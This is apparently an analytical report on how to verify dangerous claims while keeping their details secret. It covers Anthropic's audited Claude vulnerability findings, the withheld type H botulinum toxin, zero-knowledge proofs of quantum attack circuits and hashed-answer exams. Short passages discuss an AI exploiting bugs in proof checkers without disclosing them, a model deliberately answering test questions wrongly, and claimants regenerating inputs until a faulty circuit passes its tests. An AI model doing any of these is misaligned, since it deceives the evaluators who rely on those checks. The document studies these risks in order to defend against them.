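Claims about danger did less well than claims about correctness. The dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings. They matched exactly in 88.0% of cases, close to the figure Anthropic gave in April for 198 reviews. But of the 302 findings Claude rated critical, the highest level, the firms kept that rating for only 170 (56%). At the next level down, they confirmed 1,079 of 1,128 ratings (96%). A reader who knew only the overall figure would trust the critical ratings too much.

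Other assessors disagreed with Claude more often. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes an analysis of 27 published flaws with official identifiers by Echo, which sells software security. Independent scores and maintainers' ratings differed from the model's in 14 cases, and the model had overstated the danger in 13. One of the eight flaws it called critical kept that rating. Maintainers lowered another from "critical" to "low" because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. That fact concerns how people use the program and is hard to learn from its code.

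### Are the reviewed findings a fair sample?

Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious, so the 6,376 findings the firms reviewed were not a random sample of the 37,966 candidates. If they had been, the estimated share of real flaws among all candidates would be 94.2%, give or take about 0.6 percentage points. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, as of May, the model had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates (27%) as high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those and about 1,900 findings in all, so roughly nine in ten of the findings they reviewed came from the top 27%.

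The November figures alone show only that the share of all candidates that are real lies between 16%, if every unreviewed candidate is false, and 99%, if every one is true. The share is probably well above 16%, because there is no obvious reason why nearly all the less severe findings should be false. It may also be well below 94%, because Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces as a candidate before anyone has sorted them, and the most promising ones would naturally go to reviewers first. Echo made the same objection in its analysis, suggesting that the May figure of 90.8% might describe only the best candidates.

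In May, Anthropic nevertheless estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. It applied the 62.4% confirmation rate from the 1,752 reviewed findings to all 6,202 candidates that looked serious. This is more defensible than applying the rate to every candidate, because the reviewed findings came from the same severity group, but it still assumes that they resembled the other 4,450.

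Checking a random sample of the unreviewed candidates would answer the objection with little effort. With a sample of 400, reviewers could estimate the share of real flaws to within about five percentage points. Anthropic could publish the result without describing any flaw, and use the ledger to show that it had committed to the findings before anyone drew the sample.

Anthropic also chose the reviewers. It hired six security research firms, and its own staff handled a small number of cases in the early months. Neither the dashboard nor the May update gives the terms of the contracts, so readers can't tell whether the firms could publish a finding that embarrassed Anthropic. The usual worries about a paid checker apply, but these firms have less room to be lenient than most, because maintainers would soon complain if a firm approved many false reports. That protection is weaker for confirmed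 findings that no maintainer has seen, and only 1,862 of the 6,009 had reached maintainers by the reviewed route.

In April, more than 99% of the flaws were unpatched and their details were withheld, so outsiders had far less to go on. Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote in an essay on Schneier on Security that the public had seen a "highlight reel" of successes. They complained mainly that outsiders didn't know how often the model raised false alarms. Other researchers had found that models that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible but false ones in correct code. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* also noted that Anthropic hadn't reported how many findings it had validated.

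The dashboard now gives a false-alarm rate for the reviewed findings, which addresses part of this criticism. Schneier and Lie asked about the rate for the model's unfiltered output, which is still unknown. Most of the flaws credited to the programme aren't in the ledger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some of them.

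### Why the checking is slow

Anthropic explains that flaws have become easy to find but not to review. A person has to reproduce each bug, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. Maintainers then have to design a patch, and some had asked the company to slow down. In May, serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch.

The figures fit this explanation. Between 22 May and 2 November, outside firms reviewed about 27 findings a day, while Claude produced about 91 new candidates a day. The number of unreviewed candidates grew from 21,119 to 31,590. At the same pace, the firms would need more than three years to clear the backlog even if Claude found nothing more. A shortage of reviewers explains why most findings remain unchecked, but not why the checked ones can't include a random sample, which would take a few hundred of the several thousand reviews.

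The delay matters more as secrets become harder to keep. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that its bug-reporting programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, so different people are increasingly finding the same flaws. Anthropic had set its own deadlines on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same bug soon, but it shortened them on 16 November. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic no longer believes that a 90-day period of secrecy can hold.

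Anthropic will aim to disclose flaws it reports from January 2027 after 30 days if they are serious and after 45 days otherwise. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will also generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, down from 45. Project Zero will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

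Shorter deadlines bring the evidence out sooner, but they also expose users whose software isn't fixed in time. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers might burn out and give up. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer-run projects had fixed every bug the team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. By contrast, maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported. Some of those reports were recent and some may be false, but the difference suggests that a deadline that works for a few carefully chosen reports may not work for thousands.

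The two organisations also differ in how firmly they promise to publish. Project Zero will release the details on the due date whether or not a fix exists, with a few listed exceptions. Anthropic allows extensions and reserves the right to change deadlines in extenuating circumstances. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were past the 90-day limit and still hidden. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for overdue serious flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Extensions may well protect users, but they also let Anthropic decide when outsiders can check its claims.

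### A toxin that nobody else could test

Biologists tried delayed disclosure in 2013, and the result shows what can go wrong when the withheld information is needed to check whether the danger is real. Researchers at the California Department of Public Health announced the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. Botulinum toxins cause paralysis, and doctors treat the poisoning with antitoxins, which contain antibodies against particular types. The researchers had studied bacteria from an infant with botulism that made two toxins, the known type B and an unfamiliar one.

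The Californian team tested the unfamiliar toxin in mice. Antitoxins against each of the seven known types, A to G, failed to neutralise it, as did a combined product from the US Army. A fairly weak antitoxin that the team had made in rabbits against the new strain did protect mice. Biologists had traditionally recognised a new type when every existing antitoxin failed against it, so the team named this one type H.

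The authors themselves proposed withholding the gene sequence. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that they consulted several government agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FBI. The journal waived its rule that authors must deposit sequences in a public database. The plan was to publish the sequence once an effective antitoxin existed. David Relman, the biosecurity adviser who supported this approach, cautioned that it could only delay disclosure, because such data eventually get out.

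Other botulism researchers objected that they couldn't confirm the discovery. The Californian laboratory had withheld the bacteria as well as the sequence, and the CDC waited two years for a sample, according to Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded*. When the sample arrived, scientists from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin tested the toxin in mice and in cultures of nerve cells. They reported in *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H* that existing type A antitoxins eliminated its effects. The gene was a hybrid, with some regions similar to type A and others to type F. Robert Tauxe of the CDC compared the toxin to a pocket knife, with a blade like type F's in a handle like type A's. Type A antitoxin works because the immune system mainly recognises the handle.

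The team also tested combinations of antitoxins. Only those that contained both A and B protected against everything the bacteria made, because A acted on the hybrid toxin and B on the toxin already known. The combined antitoxin in the US emergency stockpile contains both.

Nobody has a firm explanation for the Californian results. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP that the older military product might have been weaker than the licensed one her team used, but she called this a guess. A weaker product would explain only part of the discrepancy, since the Californians had also tried the CDC's own type A antitoxin without success.

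The name was in dispute too. Maslanka argued that "type H" was inappropriate because type A antitoxin neutralises the toxin, and a new type should resist all existing antitoxins. Her team described it as a variant of type A, but wanted further studies with purified toxin before anyone settled the name. She added that specialists didn't fully agree on how to name genetically different toxins of the same type. Independent tests had shown whether doctors could treat the poisoning, which was the urgent question, but the toxin's classification was still open.

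The researchers had planned to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed. According to the CDC's results, a suitable one had existed all along, but other laboratories needed the withheld bacteria to discover this. A hash commitment wouldn't have helped, because it would have shown only that the sequence hadn't changed. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration already knew of the CDC's early findings when they published the sequence in December 2014.

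Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, approved of publishing the warning without the sequence, but he thought that other laboratories should have received the bacteria sooner, perhaps before the first papers appeared. He also criticised the decision to withhold the sequence from everyone. Researchers had to determine it again, when the authors could have shared it confidentially. He suggested entrusting such data to an independent third party or setting a deadline for the owner to release them. The California department replied that there had been no immediate threat and that it had chosen to proceed carefully.

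### When waiting works

Delayed disclosure works only if the hazard expires. A flaw in a web browser usually stops being dangerous once maintainers patch the program and most users install the update. Flaws in equipment that rarely gets updates may stay dangerous for years. An antitoxin can protect against a toxin roughly as a patch protects a program, if patients receive it in time. There may never be an equivalent for a method of making a pathogen spread more easily, because a vaccine would have to reach a large part of the world's population, and a hostile group might use the same method on another strain. A claimant could commit to the evidence for such a method, but it might never be safe to open the commitment.

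A delayed check also helps only those who can wait for the answer. Maintainers can't wait, but they receive the full report privately. People judging a company's reputation for finding flaws can wait for months. Whoever decides whether to release a model usually has to do so before the evidence is revealed. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and released Fable 5 to the public in June, when the ledger had revealed only 27 findings. Anyone who had to judge by then how dangerous such models were could use hardly any of the committed evidence.

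A regulator could instead require the developer to commit to its findings first and release the model only after opening most of them. Under Anthropic's new timetable, that would mean waiting about two months for serious flaws that maintainers patch on time.

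## Can a claim be proved without revealing what makes it true?

Delayed disclosure doesn't help when a secret is permanently dangerous, or when someone has to decide before the secret comes out. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, could avoid both problems. Anyone can check it immediately, without relying on a trusted checker.

### A map with hidden colours

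Suppose a claimant says it can colour a certain map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. On a large map, such a colouring can be extremely hard to find. The claimant wants to prove that it has one without showing it, so it plays a game with the questioner:

1. The claimant swaps the colours at random, for example by turning red regions blue, blue ones green and green ones red. It publishes a separate hash commitment to each region's colour, adding a long random number each time so that nobody can guess the colour.
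2. The questioner picks a border between two regions.
3. The claimant opens the commitments for those two regions, and the questioner checks that the colours differ.
4. They start again with a new random swap.

A claimant that really has a colouring passes every round. If it doesn't have one, at least one border must be wrong each time. On a map with 20 borders, the questioner has at least a 1 in 20 chance of picking a wrong one, so a liar survives 500 rounds with a chance of at most 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 in a trillion. (Anyone could colour a map that small. A map worth hiding would have more borders and need more rounds.)

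In each round, the questioner sees two different random colours. It could have made up a list of such pairs without the claimant, so it learns nothing about the colouring from the answers. If the claimant didn't randomly swap the colours before each round, the questioner could work out the colouring of the whole map.

*Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) defines three properties of such a proof for a statement R(x, w), where x is public and w is secret. Here x is the map and w is the colouring. As in a debate, completeness means that true statements pass, and soundness means that false ones fail, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about w beyond the truth of the statement.

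A debate stalls when the arbiter isn't allowed to read the disputed step. In the map game, the questioner also chooses what to inspect, but the claimant has disguised the contents so that any single piece is harmless to reveal. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s how to turn any claim with a quickly checkable proof into such a puzzle, under standard cryptographic assumptions, though the puzzle can be enormous.

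Modern tools automate most of this work. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, runs an ordinary program on secret input and produces a short proof that the program ran correctly and gave a stated result. In an example from Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a program adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5. A reader can confirm the total but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The total still reveals something about the numbers, so the programmer has to choose carefully what the program publishes.

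### Proofs about software flaws

This method suits a claim to have found a way into a program, because the program is public, the attack is secret, and a computer can run the attack against the program. *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021), from the US military's research agency, DARPA, describes two early demonstrations that the agency paid for. DARPA wanted to help researchers when software makers ignored their private reports of flaws. A proof could show that a flaw was real without giving attackers the details.

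A team led by Galois, a software research company, tested a prototype for such proofs on a known memory flaw in a tool that converts Game Boy Advance graphics. The researcher and the person checking the claim exchanged messages, and the proof took about eight minutes. The prototype worked only for programs that used a restricted set of language features.

A second team, from the security firm Trail of Bits, worked on the MSP430, a small processor common in embedded devices. The team's proof statements ranged from 86 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes, and a desktop computer took between 23 and 256 seconds to check them. In one demonstration, the team locked a smart lock, discarded the key, and proved that it had an attack that would open the lock.

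*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) proved that known flaws existed in old versions of much more widely used software: FFmpeg, which processes video, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which had let attackers read data from a server's memory. To make the proofs practical, the tool simplifies the program using its public inputs and reveals selected information about which parts of the code ran, which could give an attacker a hint about where to look. The tool also labels stored data so that a proof can state precisely what counts as a leak of information, such as the one in OpenSSL.

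These demonstrations all started from flaws that were already public or from attacks on small devices. More recent tools can handle larger computations. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how someone could prove that a hidden series of transactions would drain money from a blockchain program, while publishing only fingerprints of the accounts before and after the attack. Blockchains suit this kind of proof because their rules specify exactly how every program runs, so an attack that works in the proof should also work on the real system.

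Such a proof would show that the attack works, whereas a hash in Anthropic's ledger shows only that a bug report exists.

### Google's secret circuits

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a new attack. The claim came from human researchers, but it raised the same problem as a hazardous claim by an AI system, because proving it would ordinarily mean revealing the attack.

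Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, software updates and most cryptocurrencies. A large enough quantum computer could break it using Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built such a computer yet, and how long that takes will depend partly on how large it has to be. Researchers measure that size in logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates, which are basic operations that take a lot of computing resources.

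In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported two versions of a quantum attack on elliptic curve cryptography. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. They estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could run either version in minutes, nearly a twentyfold reduction in size. They withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of quantum operations.

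The team had published similar circuits before, but now thought that detailed plans might help attackers. Replacing the vulnerable cryptography will take much longer than patching an ordinary program, so delaying publication by a few months would not have been enough. Saying nothing was also risky, because people who overestimated the resources an attack would need might put off the replacement. An estimate without evidence could also cause damage by itself, since a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. Babbush and Neven (2026) said in Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that they had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to use the same method.

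The proof is about a public program that takes a secret circuit as its input:

1. The program computes the circuit's hash and publishes it.
2. It feeds the circuit's own contents into a random-number generator, which produces 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input, compares the results with the correct answers, and counts the qubits and operations.
4. It stops with an error if any answer is wrong or any count exceeds the stated limit.

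A zkVM ran this program on each of Google's two circuits and produced a proof that the program had finished without an error. The limits for the circuit with fewer qubits were 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli-type gates and 17 million total operations. The whole attack needs a quantum computer, but an ordinary computer can simulate this part because it performs ordinary arithmetic.

The circuits perform a step called point addition, which the full attack repeats 28 times. Each repetition also needs three table lookups of 2¹⁶ gates each, so the total is

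28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 65,536) ≈ 81 million gates

That is within the 90 million the team announced. But the proof covers only the point addition, and readers have to rely on published work for the rest of the argument. The proof also revealed two of the team's design choices, though other researchers had used both before.

Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* objected that the proof covered only part of the headline claim. The security company pointed out that nobody outside Google could check the rest of the attack for mistakes, and that the figure of half a million physical qubits assumed hardware that doesn't exist yet. It also worried about the precedent, because researchers can improve or refute a published circuit but can only confirm the one statement Google chose to prove.

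Even so, strong evidence about the hardest step was enough for Symbolic Software to advise its clients to design all new systems to resist quantum attacks. The firm reasoned that moving too early would waste some money, while moving too late could permanently expose secret data.

### What 9,024 tests can show

Google's circuits don't have to be perfect, because Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions are wrong. The tests therefore have to rule out only a high error rate. If a circuit gives the wrong answer on a share e of all inputs, it passes 9,024 independent random tests with a chance of (1 − e)⁹⁰²⁴:

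| Share of inputs on which the circuit is wrong | Chance of passing all the tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4 in 10⁴⁰ |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.01% | About 41% |

The proof is thus overwhelming evidence that the circuit is right at least 99% of the time, which is all Babbush and colleagues claimed, but much weaker evidence that it is right 99.9% of the time. A reader who saw only "9,024 tests, no failures" might assume that both conclusions were equally well supported.

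In the map game, the questioner chooses each border after the claimant has committed to the colours. Google's proof has no questioner, so the circuit's contents determine the tests. The claimant can't choose the inputs directly, but it can keep altering a faulty circuit until it gets a set of tests that the circuit passes. Even a change that doesn't affect the circuit's arithmetic, such as flipping a bit twice, produces a completely new set of tests. A circuit that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs would need about 8,300 such changes, on average, before it passed. The claimant can make these attempts privately and publish only the one that passes.

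Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) describe this happening in practice in *ECDSA.Fail*. They ran an open contest to build the most efficient point-addition circuit, with tests modelled on Google's. Entrants can append a harmless tail that encodes any 48-bit number, which gives them about 281 trillion test sets to choose from. By the formula above, someone who could search them all could expect to pass with a circuit that was wrong on about 0.37% of inputs, but not with one that was wrong on 1%.

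Long and colleagues retested some of the circuits on 50,000 inputs that didn't depend on the circuit, and found success rates close to 100%. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) goes further by fixing the circuits and the analysis before generating fresh inputs.

An AI system could easily make millions of attempts, so a designer should calculate soundness for the largest number the system could make. Alternatively, the claimant could publish a hash of the circuit before somebody else supplies the random numbers for the tests. The claimant could still commit to many circuits, but readers could count the published hashes.

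### A false proof that passed

These calculations assume that the checking program works as intended. Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof that it had a point-addition circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. It had no such circuit, but it had found bugs in the program Google wrote to simulate and count the gates, and Google's original checker accepted the false proof.

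Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues issued a corrected version on 15 April. Trail of Bits said the forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims. An expert would have been suspicious of a circuit with no Toffoli gates, but Trail of Bits could have claimed a believable number of them, and the proof would then have looked exactly like a real breakthrough.

The bugs were in Google's own code, but a proof depends on other software too. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines compilers, which translate human-written code into instructions a computer can run. A zkVM proves that those instructions ran correctly, so if the compiler makes a mistake, the result can be a valid proof about the wrong program. The paper also describes a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost Payy, a payment system, about $1.9 million. Payy had described its rules correctly, but the proof software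 it relied on had a bug.

*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in zkVMs already in use, all of which threatened soundness. The maintainers have since fixed them. These findings support Trail of Bits' view that a zero-knowledge proof still requires trust, but moves it from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers.

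This result is a problem for claims by AI systems, because a model that can find thousands of flaws in browsers and operating systems may also be able to find one in the software that checks its proofs, and it would have no reason to disclose the flaw. One defence is to require proofs from two independently written systems, so that a forger has to defeat both. Unlike a second secure enclave, a second proof system doesn't give attackers another place to steal the evidence, because the claimant can produce both proofs on its own computers.

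Secrecy also depends on choosing the right kind of proof. The software that Google used starts by producing a compact proof that doesn't guarantee secrecy, so the team had to wrap it in a second kind that does. If the wrong choice exposed a software flaw, the harm would be limited because maintainers can eventually patch the program, but nobody could undo the leak of a dangerous biological method.

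Publishing the checker in full is probably the best protection. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had released a well-documented simulator and instructions for making proofs. Google could let everyone examine the test while keeping the circuit secret.

### The secret lasts two months

On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026) published full circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* that use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) puts the gap between the two announcements at 63 days. By late July, more than a hundred people and their AI agents, building on one another's published work in the contest that Long and colleagues describe, had produced a circuit that needed even fewer resources.

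| Point-addition circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Available to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Proof only |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | Proof only |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Full circuit |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Full circuit |
| Contest winner in July, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Full circuit |

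Long and colleagues caution that the groups count resources differently, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, these results make Google's original claim much more credible, because outsiders have now built circuits of about the size Google said was possible. The proof held up well as evidence but failed within a few months as a way of keeping a secret.

Craig Gidney, who had devised Google's method, was not surprised. Gidney (2026) explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the most resource-intensive part of point addition is a multiplication, and that his team had already published a more efficient way to multiply in a paper on a different algorithm. The team knew that anyone who read its earlier papers could work out the secret. Gidney had first wanted to publish the circuits, but others questioned whether that was wise, and the zero-knowledge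 proof was a compromise.

Gidney gives three reasons he would expect the method to fail even without those earlier papers. First, announcing a secret attracts attention, which in a field as small as quantum computing could multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. The contest was a direct result of Google's paper. Second, knowing that a solution exists can be a large part of finding it, because nobody has to worry about wasting months on something impossible. Third, criminals and hostile governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the answer. Gidney thinks it would be foolish to publish such a proof if quantum computers of the necessary size already existed. He concludes that "we should just publish openly."

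His objections are strong, but they apply to any credible announcement that leaves out the details. A trusted checker's attestation would also attract attention, show that a solution exists and identify who has it, as Anthropic's ledger does. A zero-knowledge proof makes these problems worse only because it is more convincing. If the claim came from an AI system, identifying who has the solution would probably lead thieves to try to steal the model, which could be easier than forcing a researcher to talk.

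Open publication also suits quantum attacks better than some other hazards. Nobody can run Google's circuits today, and replacements for the vulnerable cryptography already exist. If a laboratory had found a way to make a pathogen more contagious, the same objections would be a reason to say nothing. Google's argument for announcing the resources an attack would need depends on people being able to use the warning to protect themselves. Trail of Bits adds that defenders eventually need the details as well, so a proof can't replace later disclosure.

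### What a computer can check

A zero-knowledge proof works only for a statement precise enough for a computer to check. "This program is insecure" is too vague, but a claimant can prove that "there is an input that makes version 3 of this program reveal the contents of a protected file" by supplying such an input in secret.

A trusted checker can judge a software attack by its effect without understanding how the attack works. The checker sets up an isolated copy of the program, puts a secret file where an outsider shouldn't be able to read it, runs the attack, and sees whether it retrieves the file's contents. In the smart-lock demonstration, the effect was the lock opening. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the same test succeeded in a simulation, without giving the attack to anyone.

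The proof is useful only if the simulation matches the real system, which is much easier to achieve for a small processor than for a browser on a modern computer. The statement being proved also has to describe something that matters, since many inputs that crash a program are useless to an attacker. A simulation also can't settle how dangerous the flaw is, because that depends on facts outside the program.

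Reassuring claims are harder to prove than claims that a flaw exists. One secret input is enough to prove a flaw, but proving that no such input exists takes a mathematical argument about the whole program, because the claim covers every possible input. In 2021, Galois was working towards zero-knowledge proofs of this kind, to show that a program is free of memory flaws. Testing a large random sample, as Google did, can show that failures are rare, but an attacker needs only one and will look for it deliberately.

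A claim about a living organism has no equivalent of the isolated copy, because no program can reliably predict from a virus's genetic sequence how easily it will spread between people. A claimant could prove that a prediction program gives a secret sequence a high score, but the virus itself might behave differently. The claimant could also prove that it had analysed secret experimental results correctly, which would rule out bad statistics but not invented results.

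While the botulinum toxin's gene sequence was secret, its owners could have used such a proof to show that parts of the gene closely matched the gene for type A toxin. Other scientists might then have guessed earlier that type A antitoxin would work, but they would still have needed the toxin and mice to test this.

### Exams with secret answer keys

Computers can sometimes check what a model knows about biology, even if they can't check a new biological discovery. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes an exam to test such knowledge. Ordinary AI tests come with published answers, which for a test on biological weapons would amount to a handbook. A hashmark publishes the questions but replaces the answers with their hashes.

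Several experts prepare the exam with an auditor, who never sees the answers in readable form:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, combines each answer with its question, hashes the result, and sends the questions and hashes to the auditor.
2. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who send back hashes of their own answers or leave a question blank.
3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes differ.
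4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.

A developer can then ask a model the questions, hash its answers in the same way and count the matches. The experts' agreement replaces the usual review of an answer key, though it would not catch a mistake they all made.

The answers have to be exact, because changing a single character changes the hash. Bricman suggests asking for the standard name of a chemical, for example. An explanation wouldn't work, since two experts would never phrase it identically. The answers also have to be too obscure to guess, which rules out yes-or-no questions because anyone could try both answers.

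To make guessing harder, Bricman uses a hash function that is deliberately slow and needs a lot of memory. With his suggested settings, one ordinary processor core computes about one hash a minute, so an attacker with a list of 10,000 candidate answers would need about seven days to try them all. This deters guessing but doesn't prevent it, because the work divides easily between machines and a thousand cores would finish in ten minutes. Including the question in the hash at least forces the attacker to start again for each question.

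An attacker can also use a language model to put the most likely answers first. If the right answer is among the model's best 100 guesses, one core finds it in less than two hours. Bricman replies that such a model already has some of the knowledge, but the attacker still learns from the hash which of the 100 guesses is right. An honest tester learns the same thing whenever a model's answer matches, so anyone with a model good enough to pass the exam can learn the exam's answers.

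The questions can be hazardous too, since they show which subjects experts consider dangerous. Bricman suggests mixing in many less sensitive questions as false leads, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions concern serious hazards, a model could score 90% while getting all of those wrong, or 10% by getting only those right.

The greatest weakness is that a model can deliberately answer wrongly. The hashes then don't match, and the tester can't distinguish this from ignorance. A developer can also lie about the score. Bricman hoped that zero-knowledge proofs might one day show that a developer had run a particular model on the real questions and reported the true result, but they would not show that the model had answered as well as it could. An honestly reported high score is therefore good evidence of dangerous knowledge, but a low score is poor evidence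 of safety. A hashmark also can't test a claim to have discovered something new, because the experts must know every answer in advance.

### Proofs without a second debater

Many claims depend partly on human judgement, such as whether a study has serious flaws or whether a contract is clear. Ordinary cryptographic proofs don't work for these claims because no program defines the right answer. Debate can be used for them because the arbiter may consult a person about the disputed step, but this requires a second AI system that is as capable as the first and has a reason to expose the first one's errors.

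In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether one AI system could convince a weak arbiter by itself. They describe the system's work as a computation that sometimes consults an "oracle", a source of answers, such as a human expert or a database, whose inner workings nobody can see. Earlier work had shown that no efficient single-system method works for every such computation. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the arbiter has to check them all.

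Chen and colleagues therefore look for cases where it doesn't. In one, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if up to a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The arbiter can then check a random selection of the answers. In their most efficient version, the number of answers the arbiter checks grows in proportion to 1/ε and doesn't depend on how many the claimant used. If the result can survive errors in 1% of the answers, the arbiter needs a few hundred checks, even if the claimant consulted the oracle a million times. This version is sound only against a claimant with limited computing power, which is a reasonable assumption for an AI system.

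In the other case, the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, and the arbiter has to consult it only once. A database can be put into this form, but nobody knows how to do the same for human judgement in general.

Asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer can make a computation more robust. Chen and colleagues think that many tasks involving human judgement should be robust anyway, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could overturn isn't worth much.

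The method removes the questioner but doesn't hide the evidence. It is designed to save the arbiter work, and the claimant sends the arbiter the oracle questions and answers selected for checking. If one of those contains hazardous detail, the arbiter reads it, and so does any human expert who has to confirm the answer.

Robustness to errors might still allow a claimant to withhold some answers. If a result holds even when 1% of the answers are wrong, the arbiter could in principle count each refusal as an error and accept the result as long as refusals and errors together stayed below 1%. An honest claimant could then withhold a few hazardous answers without losing, and a liar would gain nothing by withholding the same number. This could work for a broad conclusion drawn from thousands of separate judgements, but not for an attack on a program, which usually fails if a single step is wrong.

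## What can harmless substitute questions establish?

When a claimant can't show its evidence, a questioner can ask a proxy question, a harmless question whose answer people take as evidence about a hazardous one. Anyone can read both the proxy question and its answer, whereas Bricman's hashmarks keep the dangerous question and conceal the answer. But the proxy's answer is only indirect evidence about the claim, and somebody has to work out how much it proves.

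### Knowledge, practice and consequences

The simplest proxy is a knowledge question about something a truthful claimant would need to understand. If a claimant says it has broken into a program, the questioner might ask a textbook question, such as what can go wrong when software writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. If it says a certain change would help a pathogen spread, the questioner might ask another textbook question, such as why a transmission experiment needs a control group.

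The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a public set of multiple-choice substitute questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the questions cover "prerequisite, adjacent, or component knowledge" and leave out anything too sensitive to publish. The chemistry part has 408 questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. Beam, a model that anyone can download, scored 62.4%, and the models in the comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection AI measured the probability that each model assigned to the labels A, B, C and D, and counted the most probable label as its answer. The models didn't have to write anything, so they couldn't refuse to answer.

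A practice task resembles the dangerous task but is much safer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls these "benign proxy tasks" and gives making medicines and growing low-risk bacteria as examples. Researchers use them partly because directly testing how well AI helps people make weapons could violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. For a claim about software, the equivalent is attacking a deliberately flawed program built for training.

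Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of both kinds on a model that writes code. For one biology test, experts identified 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones and wrote 60 laboratory protocols for them. Meta turned the protocols into 400 multiple-choice questions, for example about missing steps. Its model answered 43.6% correctly, and three other models scored between 46.0% and 51.0%. Meta also had all four models attack ten practice machines from an online training site. None broke into a machine, although on average they completed 41% to 54% of the intermediate steps. Meta calls its hacking exercises "partial proxies" because they lack the monitoring and human defenders of a real company network.

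A consequence question asks for something that should hold if the claim is true and that is safe to reveal. For example, someone who claims to have entered a locked room should be able to report a number written on the wall inside. In many hacking competitions, the organisers hide a short piece of text, called a flag, inside a system, and players prove they broke in by reporting it. Meta's model attempted 40 challenges from such competitions and solved 10. Reflection AI used a related check in an exercise on designing DNA sequences. A program tested whether each submission had four required properties, regardless of how the model had produced it. This check reveals more than a flag does, because the submission contains the whole design.

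A consequence can also count against a claim, as when an existing antitoxin worked on the supposedly new type of botulinum toxin.

### How much a pass should count

An arbiter can calculate how far a proxy should change its opinion. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the arbiter thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that claimants pass a certain proxy 90% of the time if their claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. After one pass, the chance that the claim is true is

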